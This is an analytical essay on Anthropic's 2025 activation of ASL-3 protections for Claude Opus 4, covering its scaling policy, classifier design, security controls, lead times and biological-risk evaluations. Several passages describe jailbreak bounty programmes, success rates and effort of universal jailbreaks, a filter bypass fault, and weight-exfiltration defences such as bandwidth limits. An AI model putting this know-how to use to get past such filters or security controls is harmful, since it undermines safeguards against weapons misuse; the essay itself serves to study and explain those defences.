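# Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 activation as a precedent for triggered obligations and release timing

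## The policy and what ASL-3 required

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude family of AI models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had applied to any earlier model, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic wrote in that day's announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its *System Card* (2025), the technical report on the model, called the step a "precautionary, provisional action".

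The protections come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company first published in September 2023 and has revised several times since. Version 2.2 governed the release. It took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, and stayed in force until a complete rewrite replaced it on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

The policy sets two standards for each ASL. The Deployment Standard deals with misuse of a model that Anthropic offers to the public, such as getting its help with a biological weapon. The Security Standard deals with theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, which would let someone run it without safeguards.

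### From threshold to protections

The RSP is an example of an if-then commitment. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y, and will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to put them in place. Such a commitment creates a triggered obligation, a duty that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. Part of its appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who expect them never to appear can agree on what should happen if they do. A developer can also plan by treating a forecast of when a model will meet the condition as the deadline for the mitigations.

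Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires a set of safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which the existing protections would no longer keep risk acceptable. The company evaluates models to determine whether they have reached a threshold.

The levels are loosely based on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. When Anthropic (2023) introduced the scheme, it noted that the analogy is weak in one respect, because the pathogens at the top biosafety levels exist, whereas nobody has built the systems that the higher AI levels describe. It therefore defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 at first, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

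The threshold at issue in May 2025 was CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Anthropic framed the question as how much further would-be attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise, would get with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023. The company conceded in a footnote that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

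Crossing the CBRN-3 threshold requires both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard. CBRN-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, corresponds to ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet specified. AI R&D-4, the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research, requires the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written argument about misalignment risks.

Anthropic tests models in two steps. It first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full testing. Under Version 2.2, a model qualifies if it has either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with gains in algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. A model that meets neither condition needs no further tests, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy,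 may still order them.

The full assessment has four parts. Anthropic must

- map the most likely and most consequential routes to harm, and argue that it has left out none that carries substantial risk;
- run tests that provide strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- try hard to draw out the model's best performance, using versions without safety training, on the assumption that attackers may break the safeguards or steal the weights;
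- forecast, informally, whether further training and better techniques will raise the results before the next round of tests.

The assessment should ideally finish within about a month. Anthropic must show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If it cannot, it must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It then has to implement the ASL-3 safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model does not also need ASL-4.

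### What ASL-2 and ASL-3 ask for

ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model before Opus 4. Its deployment measures are published model cards, an enforced usage policy, training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated misuse detection, filters on fine-tuning products, and channels for users to report dangerous outputs. Its security measures aim for a system that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers.

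The stricter ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires safeguards to be robust to *persistent* attempts to misuse the capability in question. Anthropic must satisfy seven criteria to claim that it meets the standard.

1. Threat modelling. Map the ways in which an adversary could cause a catastrophe with the deployed model, and keep the map up to date.
2. Defence in depth. Build several layers of protection, so that one layer catches what another misses.
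3. Red-teaming. Have testers attack the system, and show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get, with any consistency, information that adds greatly to their ability to cause catastrophic harm.
4. Rapid remediation. Show that the company will find and fix break-ins quickly enough that they give no meaningful help to an adversary. The usual break-in is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards.
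5. Monitoring. State in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted level of risk, and review its performance regularly.
6. Trusted users. Decide who may use a version with fewer safeguards, and show that other controls, such as vetting and logging, give equivalent assurance.
7. Third-party environments. Document how the model meets all of this when it runs on a partner's systems.

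None of the seven criteria specifies a number. In a footnote to the red-teaming criterion, Anthropic explained that it had left open the hours of testing, the level of access and the pass mark because the right values depend on how good the monitoring and the response to jailbreaks are. It added in the same footnote that a developer that releases a model's weights, or lets untrusted users fine-tune it without moderation, may find the criterion difficult or impossible to meet, since fine-tuning probably strips safeguards easily.

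Much depends on how Anthropic interprets its own standard. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adopts a "largely qualitative" interpretation, under which the company must identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help someone build a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in those paths. The report acknowledges but rejects stricter readings that would require the company to guard against every path to harm or have safeguards that work every time. Its textual argument seems sound, because the criteria on remediation and monitoring make little sense unless some attacks will succeed, but it does not settle how large an obstacle must be to count as "significant". This affects timing, because a company can meet a milder version of the standard sooner than a demanding one.

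The Security Standard is more specific about which attackers it is meant to stop. It covers hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new attack chains. It also excludes insiders with access to the systems that process model weights, an exclusion that Anthropic widened in the amendment of 14 May 2025. Anthropic omits the strongest outside attackers because it expects a model at this level to add little to what they can already do, which the follow-up assessment is supposed to confirm.

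Anthropic must make itself "highly protected" against attempts by in-scope attackers to steal the weights. It must model the threats, linking likely attackers to the assets they want and the routes they would take. It must also follow, and where necessary extend, industry-standard security frameworks. This requirement covers access to the weights, the integrity of development software and hardware, monitoring for intruders, and staffing. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security or related work, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) put the actual share at 5.2%. The company must have plans for audits, including independent checks and attacks by outside experts. As on the deployment side, it must document how the weights stay protected in a partner's environment.

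### If the protections are not ready

Version 2.2 has a section on what happens if a model turns out to need ASL-3 before the standard is finished. Its provisions depend on which half of the standard is missing.

| What is missing | Interim measures | If no interim measure is adequate | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Standard | Block some responses, switch to a weaker model in a particular domain, or make automated monitoring more sensitive | Withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold until the standard is met | None |
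| Security Standard | Keep the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network that meets ASL-3 | Delete the weights | Pause the training of any model of comparable or greater capability |

The interim measures come first and must provide the same level of assurance as the standard they temporarily replace, while being faster or simpler to implement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve them and share the plan with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy. If several measures would be safe enough, the company picks the one that changes least for customers.

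The withdrawal clause applies to models already in use. Anthropic may deploy a new model only if it is far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 suffices, or if the ASL-3 safeguards are in place. This rule can cause a release delay, the time a finished model waits because its required protections are not ready. Anthropic can avoid a delay by using substitute protections that offer equivalent assurance. For example, it could launch on schedule with a crude block on large parts of biology and refine the block later, though customers would get a worse product at launch. A delay is necessary only if no such substitute is available, which Anthropic expected to be rare.

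Failure to meet the Security Standard can also hold up a release, since CBRN-3 requires both the Security and Deployment Standards. It is the only shortfall that can stop training. Anthropic committed to comparing each model in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, with the model that needed the Security Standard. If the new model was at least as capable, measured in effective compute, Anthropic would pause training until it had implemented the standard and established that it was sufficient. According to a footnote, meeting the Security Standard is enough for training to continue, even if the Deployment Standard is not met. Unfinished misuse filters could therefore have kept Opus 4 off the market but could not have interrupted the training of its successor.

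They also would not necessarily have stopped Anthropic from using the model internally. The Deployment Standard covers use by employees, but since October 2024 the company has asked for access controls and monitoring for internal use instead of the intensive red-teaming that a public system must pass.

The first version of the policy stated the consequence more bluntly, committing Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply (Anthropic, 2023). Version 2.2 keeps both measures but places them after a series of milder ones.

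### On a finding, on doubt, or by choice

An obligation of this kind can take effect in three ways, and the differences matter for when it starts to bind.

The most obvious trigger is a finding that the model has crossed the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment describes the ideal experiment: give capable non-experts basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group. Nobody can run this experiment. The nearest practical equivalents, in which novices work on harmless stand-ins, are expensive and take time. Anthropic calls tests that aim at a positive finding "rule-in" evaluations, and says they are much harder and more complex than tests that aim to rule the capability out, because they typically involve trials with human participants.

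Most of Anthropic's tests are "rule-out" evaluations, which set the model a task easier than the one that matters, such as answering questions about virology. A model that does badly almost certainly cannot guide a novice through building a weapon, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it can, because answering questions is not the same as getting someone through months of laboratory work. A capable model can therefore score too well to be cleared by these tests long before anyone can prove that it is dangerous. Under version 2.2 the obligation already applies at that point, and Anthropic anticipated that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could not rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. Applying the stricter protections on this basis is a precautionary activation.

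A developer may also choose to adopt the protections before any test result. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Opus 4, Anthropic decided to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not determined by then that they were necessary. It said it wanted to be ready before the protections might be required and to start learning from their use.

A rule that applies only after testing finds that a model has reached the capability threshold takes effect last. It also rewards slow testing, because the developer can sell the model while the studies continue. If the rule instead applies while doubt remains, the developer bears the burden of slow or inconclusive testing. A company can voluntarily adopt the safeguards earlier than either rule requires, but it then decides the date itself.

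Opus 4 fits two of these descriptions. Anthropic had chosen the protections in advance, and by launch it also could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, which made them compulsory under the policy. The company nevertheless presented the step in its announcement mainly as caution that the RSP *allows*. That emphasis is understandable because the plan came before the test results, but the compulsory element is more informative for anyone using the case as a precedent. Anthropic could also remove or adjust the protections if later testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

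### A voluntary policy, judged by its author

No law required any of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the RSP as a set of protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting". Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, noted that the company could change or drop the policy at will, that it judged its own compliance, and that a breach carried no outside penalty beyond possible damage to its reputation.

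Internal procedures give the commitment some substance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide which level a model needs and whether the safeguards meet it. Before deploying a model, they must share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Trust. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic also committed to notify a US government body when a model needed stronger safeguards than ASL-2, to publish summaries of its assessments, and to commission an outside review about once a year. That review covers whether the company followed its procedures but expressly excludes whether its judgments were right.

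If the text is unintentionally ambiguous, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret it until the next revision. The board can approve changes after consulting the Trust. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk was therefore small by comparison. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

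Any pressure to have the protections ready came mostly from the market. Perrigo reports Anthropic's argument that a company that has committed not to release a model without safeguards will lose customers if the safeguards are late, and so has a commercial reason to build them early. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the magazine earlier in May, while the company was still finalising the measures, that it was "trying to be proactively prepared".

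## Preparing the safeguards, 2024 to May 2025

Anthropic began work on the ASL-3 protections long before it had a model that might need them. In the first version of the policy, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic listed the ASL-3 measures as ones it was "currently preparing" and noted that it had already started the security work. It expected the requirements to become difficult, binding constraints "in the next year or two". Opus 4 came out 20 months later, within that period.

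### Early work, May to October 2024

By the spring of 2024, Anthropic was working on both halves of the standard. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a progress report dated 20 May, set out plans to expand research on classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. The company wanted them to check the user's request, the model's answer and the conversation as a whole. It considered a compromised employee device the most serious route to theft of the model weights, so it was introducing a system that gives staff only temporary access, and only with a colleague's approval. It expected ASL-3 security to change every aspect of employees' daily work, and its security team had spent a lot of time with researchers working out how to make the changes without slowing them down.

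Outside testing began that summer. On 8 August, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that Anthropic would pay invited researchers, through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, to find universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a domain. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* linked the program to the next generation of safeguards, which the company was still developing.

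Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because of how it thinks a novice would use a model to build a weapon. It expects the process to take weeks or months and involve dozens of questions. A novice usually cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so they need reliable answers at every step. A jailbreak that extracts one answer is of little use to them. The company accepted that its protection would be weaker if a small amount of help turns out to be enough.

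On 15 October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards alongside Version 2.0 of the policy. The plans, which it described as non-binding, covered four layers of protection against misuse and 17 security measures. Many of the security measures were already in place, but Anthropic's teams were still building the misuse protections.

### How the classifiers work

The main new protection against misuse is a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues) presented the method in January 2025. One filter checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's answer as it is generated. Building the filters takes four steps.

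1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry. Without the allowed categories the filters would refuse far too much.
2. A language model without safety training writes example questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
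3. Automated tools multiply the examples by translating and rewording them and by imitating known kinds of attack. The researchers also add a large pool of harmless material.
4. The researchers train two language models on the result, one to judge inputs and one to judge outputs.

The output filter is the harder of the two to build. Users see an answer appear bit by bit, so the filter cannot wait for the end before it decides. After each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes a set limit. During training, the researchers minimise

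$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\ p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

where *T* is the length of the answer in tokens, *t*₁:*T′* is the part produced so far, and *y* is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The sum penalises a wrong estimate at every point in the answer. The other term is the usual loss for predicting the next token, with a weight λ, and keeps the model from drifting too far during training. Because the system cannot take back a decision to stop, what counts in use is the highest estimate so far. Over the course of training, the researchers therefore shift gradually from scoring each estimate separately to scoring this running maximum.

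The method suits a policy with several thresholds because developers can cover a new danger by rewriting the constitution and generating new examples, without inventing a new kind of filter. Anthropic used this flexibility before launching Opus 4 to switch from the chemical weapons filters of its later research to filters for biological weapons.

### Testing the research versions

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, and the best-known figures from the paper do not all belong to the same one.

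Human testers attacked the prototype through HackerOne. The researchers invited 405 people from 800 applicants and counted 183 as active. The experiment lasted two months, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's online summary of the work. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. This estimate may be too high because the researchers calibrated it on testers' self-reported hours.

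The task was to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the filters, to answer ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000. A grading model compared each answer with those from a model without safeguards and passed it if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail. For most of the programme, testers had one more try after learning which of their answers had passed, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get.

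None of the 113 reports the testers submitted had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. One report at first seemed to succeed completely, because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

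The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to sell. The researchers then built an improved version, this time aimed at chemical weapons, with smaller filters, a longer list of permitted content and recalibrated limits. They tested it on 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts of kinds excluded from the training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time with ordinary safety training alone and less than 5% of the time with the filters. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The filters also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

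These are good results with tolerable drawbacks, but the improved version, which a company could deploy, had only automated testing. The paper's thousands of hours of human testing were spent on an earlier version that no company could deploy. Human attackers adapt to the defenses they meet, so I would give the automated figure less weight than its precision suggests.

In early 2025, Anthropic partly filled the gap with a public challenge to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported that 339 people got past the filters on the first question and that four of them did so on all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Universal jailbreaks were therefore possible, but they took skilled people about a working week.

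Anthropic also argued that even successful jailbreaks yield poorer answers than an unguarded model gives. Its data support this for seven of the eight questions. On the other, the successful attackers' answers averaged 4.8 points, slightly above the unguarded model's 4.4. The testers also had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, as the company acknowledged, so their scores probably understate what a determined attacker could extract. The evidence that jailbreaks take a lot of effort is stronger than the evidence that they make the answers worse.

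### From the February warning to the launch

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 on 24 February 2025. It judged the model to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold, but noted some improvement on proxy tasks for biological weapons work and warned that future models would soon be near or over the threshold. After this launch, on a date it has not published, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next top model in any case, so the classifier team had a deadline that did not depend on test results.

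In May, Anthropic again invited outside researchers to attack its classifiers, using an updated version that was not yet in public use, as described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Opus 4 was not out yet, so the classifiers guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet during this test. Rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, and Anthropic calculated that the top reward would pay a skilled tester $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours to find. The bounty and other testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company reported that it had a remedy for each. After the launch of Opus 4, it made the programme permanent on that model.

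The production filters differed from the ones that outsiders had attacked in the earlier programmes. They were smaller models with a lower target for wrongly blocked requests, and at first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic warned that the earlier results did not guarantee that the new filters would be as robust. In its own automated tests of the release candidate, the filters blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts based on 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks taken from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the previous system.

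The safeguards blocked much less on two published sets of biology questions, 64.6% on one and 72.3% on the other. Anthropic had not aimed for 100% on these sets, because both exclude the most dangerous material. The safeguards blocked every item from an internal trial that was closer to the attacks Anthropic had in mind.

### The security controls

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for ASL-3 and gave the most prominence to four of them. Many of the controls were standard practice at other security-conscious companies.

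- **Two-party authorisation.** An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account is then less likely to reach the weights.
- **Allowlisted software.** Company devices run only approved programs. Together with monitoring software, this blocks less sophisticated malware on the laptops that Anthropic regarded as a likely way in.
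- **Controls on code changes.** Some changes to sensitive code need additional reviewers, every change needs a cryptographic signature, and critical parts of the code have designated owners. Claude helps to review routine changes.
- **Limits on outbound bandwidth.** The company restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

The bandwidth limits, the most unusual of the four, take advantage of the size of the weights. For illustration, a one-terabyte file would take about nine days to send over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second, which gives defenders time to notice even if the attacker has broken through everything else. The limits were in operation at launch in May 2025 but were still preliminary. Anthropic expected to reach a point "over time" where stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult.

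Staffing is harder to interpret. In May 2024 Anthropic said that around 8% of its employees worked in security-adjacent areas and that it expected this share to grow. A year later the share was 5.2%. The number of security staff may still have risen if the rest of the company grew faster, or Anthropic may have changed how it counted them. It published no headcounts with either figure, so the fall is not evidence of a smaller effort, but it does not fit the growth the company had predicted.

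### The October plan against the May safeguards

The table compares the plans from October 2024 with the two reports that Anthropic published in May 2025 to check how much of the intended system existed at launch. Anthropic listed only selected security measures in May, so an item it did not mention may still have been in place.

| Planned in October 2024 | Reported in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Protection against misuse** | |
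| Access controls with vetting of partners | In place: exemptions from some filtering for vetted users |
| Real-time classifiers on inputs and outputs | In place, for biological weapons only |
| Slower, more detailed monitoring after the fact | In place |
| Jailbreak detection and rapid response | In place; fixes often possible in 1–10 days |
| **Security** | |
| Access management and compartmentalisation | Partly: role-based access and separated networks, no mention of clearance levels |
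| Secure tools for researchers | No separate mention |
| Software inventory | No mention |
| Checks on third-party software | In place |
| Proof of where software packages come from | In place: signature checks in the build process |
| Only approved software on company devices | In place |
| Rapid updates of devices | Partly: device health monitoring, no mention of updates |
| Hardware from vetted suppliers | In place |
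| Executive Risk Council | No mention |
| Multi-party approval for access to weights | In place |
| Infrastructure defined in code and reviewed | Partly: security review, no mention of definition in code |
| Standards for cloud configuration | In place |
| Outside attack exercises | In place |
| Central security logs | In place |
| Monitoring of access to critical assets | In place |
| Decoys, such as fake weights | In place: decoy systems |
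| Physical security with sweeps for surveillance devices | Partly: layered office security, no mention of sweeps |
| **Not in the October plan** | |
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | In place in preliminary form |

All four misuse layers were in place, although the real-time filters had a narrower scope than the plan suggested. Of the 17 security items, ten closely match the May report, four partly match it and three don't appear in it. Anthropic had therefore built most of what it described seven months earlier. The match is only limited evidence of delivery, because the company chose the level of detail in both documents and already had many of the security measures when it published the plan.

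The bandwidth limits are the clearest addition to the plan. Their absence from it suggests that Anthropic had not settled the security standard by October 2024, or chose not to reveal this part of it.

### From a research result to a working product

About four months passed between the classifier paper and the launch of Opus 4, even though retraining a classifier is quick. Anthropic wrote in its safeguards report that creating a new classifier in response to a jailbreak takes 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it takes another one or two hours. Deploying it to production could add days.

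The best explanation of where the rest of the time goes comes from Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and advised its Responsible Scaling Officer. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, listed the jobs that even moderate robustness to jailbreaks requires of different parts of the company:

- build the filters into the systems that serve customers;
- make them run smoothly and cheaply while keeping them strong enough;
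- keep changing those systems as the filters change;
- deal with complaints from customers whose legitimate requests the filters block;
- decide which customers get an exemption;
- make sure that partners who offer Claude on their own platforms run the same filters under the same basic rules.

A research team can do little of this alone. The departments involved have different managers and priorities, and their staff have their own views on what is dangerous. Anthropic also had to report to its board and the public on why it believed the safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on that report, recalls having to gather information from many sources, which also exposed the weakest points in the protections.

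Karnofsky thinks the policy made these people cooperate. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to coordinate the rest. He believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of robustness without something very much like the RSP. He is not a neutral witness, since he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's own. But he also admits he is unsure whether the goal was worth all the energy it received, which makes his account more credible. He explains why deployment took additional months but not how long each task took.

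Karnofsky is less favourable about the security work. He says the company focused heavily on a few measures, especially the bandwidth limits, and worries that it neglected more ordinary security improvements as a result. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it meant stopping even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably met even without the bandwidth limits. The date on which the security standard was ready therefore depends on which group was right.

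### Three possible lead times

Anyone using the episode to plan for a future obligation will want to know the lead time, which is the time from the start of work on a set of protections until they are ready for use. Three intervals in the public record could measure it, all ending with the release on 22 May 2025.

| Starting point | Arithmetic | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the policy, 19 September 2023 | 20 months to 19 May 2025, plus 3 days | About 20 months |
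| Published ASL-3 plans, 15 October 2024 | 16 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 28 + 31 + 30 + 22 days | 219 days, about 7 months |
| Launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 4 + 31 + 30 + 22 days | 87 days |

The 20-month figure measures the time from Anthropic's public commitment to its first use of the standard. It is the closest of the three to a full lead time, but it does not measure continuous work. The company rewrote the standard halfway through, and for most of the period no model was close enough to the threshold to make the work urgent. The starting point is also uncertain, because some of the security work predates the policy.

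The 219 days counted from October 2024 are the time between a fairly detailed design and its use. They are not the time needed to carry out the plan from scratch, because they leave out a great deal of earlier work. By October, the classifier research and the new access controls had been under way since at least May and the first bounty since August, and many of the security measures were finished.

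Anthropic released a model with ASL-3 safeguards 87 days after publicly warning that its next models might need them. Those 87 days covered the final stage of preparation, when Anthropic adapted the filters to biological weapons, tested them again and put them into production. At the time of the warning, it had already been preparing for 17 months and had published a working method. A developer that started at the warning would also have had to do the research behind that method.

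The end date is also a problem, because a release date shows when the safeguards and the model were both ready but not which was ready first. All three intervals are too long if the safeguards were finished weeks before the model, and too short if the bandwidth limits are counted as unfinished at launch. The warning time is the period from the start of work on the protections until the model that needs them is otherwise ready for release. It cannot be calculated from these dates because Anthropic has not published when Opus 4 was ready apart from its safeguards.

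## The decision to activate without a finding, May 2025

While some of Anthropic's staff were putting the filters into production, others were testing whether Opus 4 needed them. The Frontier Red Team ran the tests, and a second internal group criticised its report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The testers examined versions of the model from several points in its training, including some without safety training. Their report counted every score that any version achieved, so a strong result from one version still counted if another did poorly.

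CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon, but nearly all of Anthropic's own tests concerned biology. For chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose results it does not publish. The public case for the activation is therefore almost entirely about biological weapons.

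### The trial with and without the model

In the most direct test, a controlled trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Anthropic recruited the participants through two outside firms, and biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

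The control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reports the ratio of the two averages as the model's uplift:

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{\text{average score with the model}}{\text{average score without it}} = \frac{63\%}{25\%} \approx 2.5$$

The company's own uplift figure, presumably calculated from unrounded scores, is 2.53. Its threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would increase it significantly.

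Opus 4's result was therefore below the lower threshold, in the acceptable range. With a control group at 25%, a 2.8-fold uplift corresponds to an average score of 70%, and the Opus 4 group scored seven points lower. Anthropic still judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

This reading was reasonable because the policy requires more than a score below the line. Anthropic must show that a model is unlikely to reach the threshold even after outsiders have improved it with widely accessible techniques, so the score needs some headroom. The groups were also small, and the company gave both averages a margin of 13 points. Adding 13 points to only the Opus 4 group's score would raise the uplift to about 3.0.

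The grading was another source of doubt. In February, Anthropic had reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Deloitte regraded that trial with an updated rubric, the figure fell to 1.53, a drop of more than a quarter. Opus 4 was only about a tenth below the threshold, so a change in grading rules could easily have put it above.

No model could have reached the upper threshold of 5, because even a perfect average score would have produced an uplift of only 4 over this control group. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as a sign of significant risk. If that meant a difference of 80 points between the groups, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 75 points. If it meant an average score of 80% with the model, the threshold used in the February trial, Opus 4 missed it by 17 points.

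Other evidence indicated that the model was less dangerous than the ratio suggests. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. Writing a plan is also very different from doing laboratory work, and Anthropic called trials of this kind "substantially weaker proxies" for the real world. A later laboratory trial, discussed in *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, found no significant benefit to novices from access to language models.

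Despite its faults, the trial gave Anthropic information that its competitors may not have had. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

### What separated Opus 4 from the other models

Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Sonnet 4's results, and those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February, help show which evidence influenced the decision to activate ASL-3 for Opus 4.

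| Evaluation | Mark set by Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, uplift | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more significant added risk | 1.53 after regrading | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 69.7% on the single task reported in February | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | No figure in February | 63.5% | 72% |
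| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 18 (17 in the February report) | 17 | 17 |
| Laboratory skills questions | Human level on all four sets | Behind Opus 4 on three sets | Close to human level | Human level or better on three sets |
| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | Complete the task for at least one pathogen | Not met | Not met | Not met |
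| Deloitte specialists' attempts to get dangerous help | No fixed mark | ASL-3 not warranted | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm | Substantially increased risk in some areas |

Several of these tests barely distinguished the models. All three models scored above the expert average on the virology questions, which Anthropic considered too easy to still be informative. On the weapons knowledge questions, Opus 4 did no better than its predecessor and scored far below the threshold, although the company considered the manual grading unreliable. Anthropic had written in February that the laboratory skills questions were no longer a valid way to rule out ASL-3, but it included them again in May.

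The differences were in the planning trial, the long virology tasks and the specialists' assessment. In the virology tasks, the model had to work through a complex process from start to finish, using software tools. Opus 4 scored 83% on the first task, above Anthropic's 80% threshold for ruling ASL-3 *in*. The company did not treat this as a finding and wrote only that the results increased its concern.

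There are good reasons not to base a finding on that score. It was the best of five attempts, and a novice often could not tell which attempt was the good one. Opus 4 also stayed below 80% on the second task. Still, the model had crossed one of Anthropic's own cutoffs for a positive result, so the statement that Anthropic had made no finding describes the company's judgement of the evidence as a whole.

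The decision to release Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 was less clear-cut than the label suggests. Both of the model's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules call for additional evaluation. Its uplift of 1.70 was measured on an earlier version, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model. The company planned further tests but did not expect them to change its decision. The best support for that decision is Deloitte's assessment that Sonnet 4 was similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4.

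Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also scored in the middle zone in February, and Anthropic had cleared it. Its 69.7% score is probably not comparable with the May scores, since Anthropic wrote in May that Sonnet 4 did slightly better than 3.7 on both tasks. A score in the middle zone had evidently never been enough to trigger ASL-3 without support from other tests.

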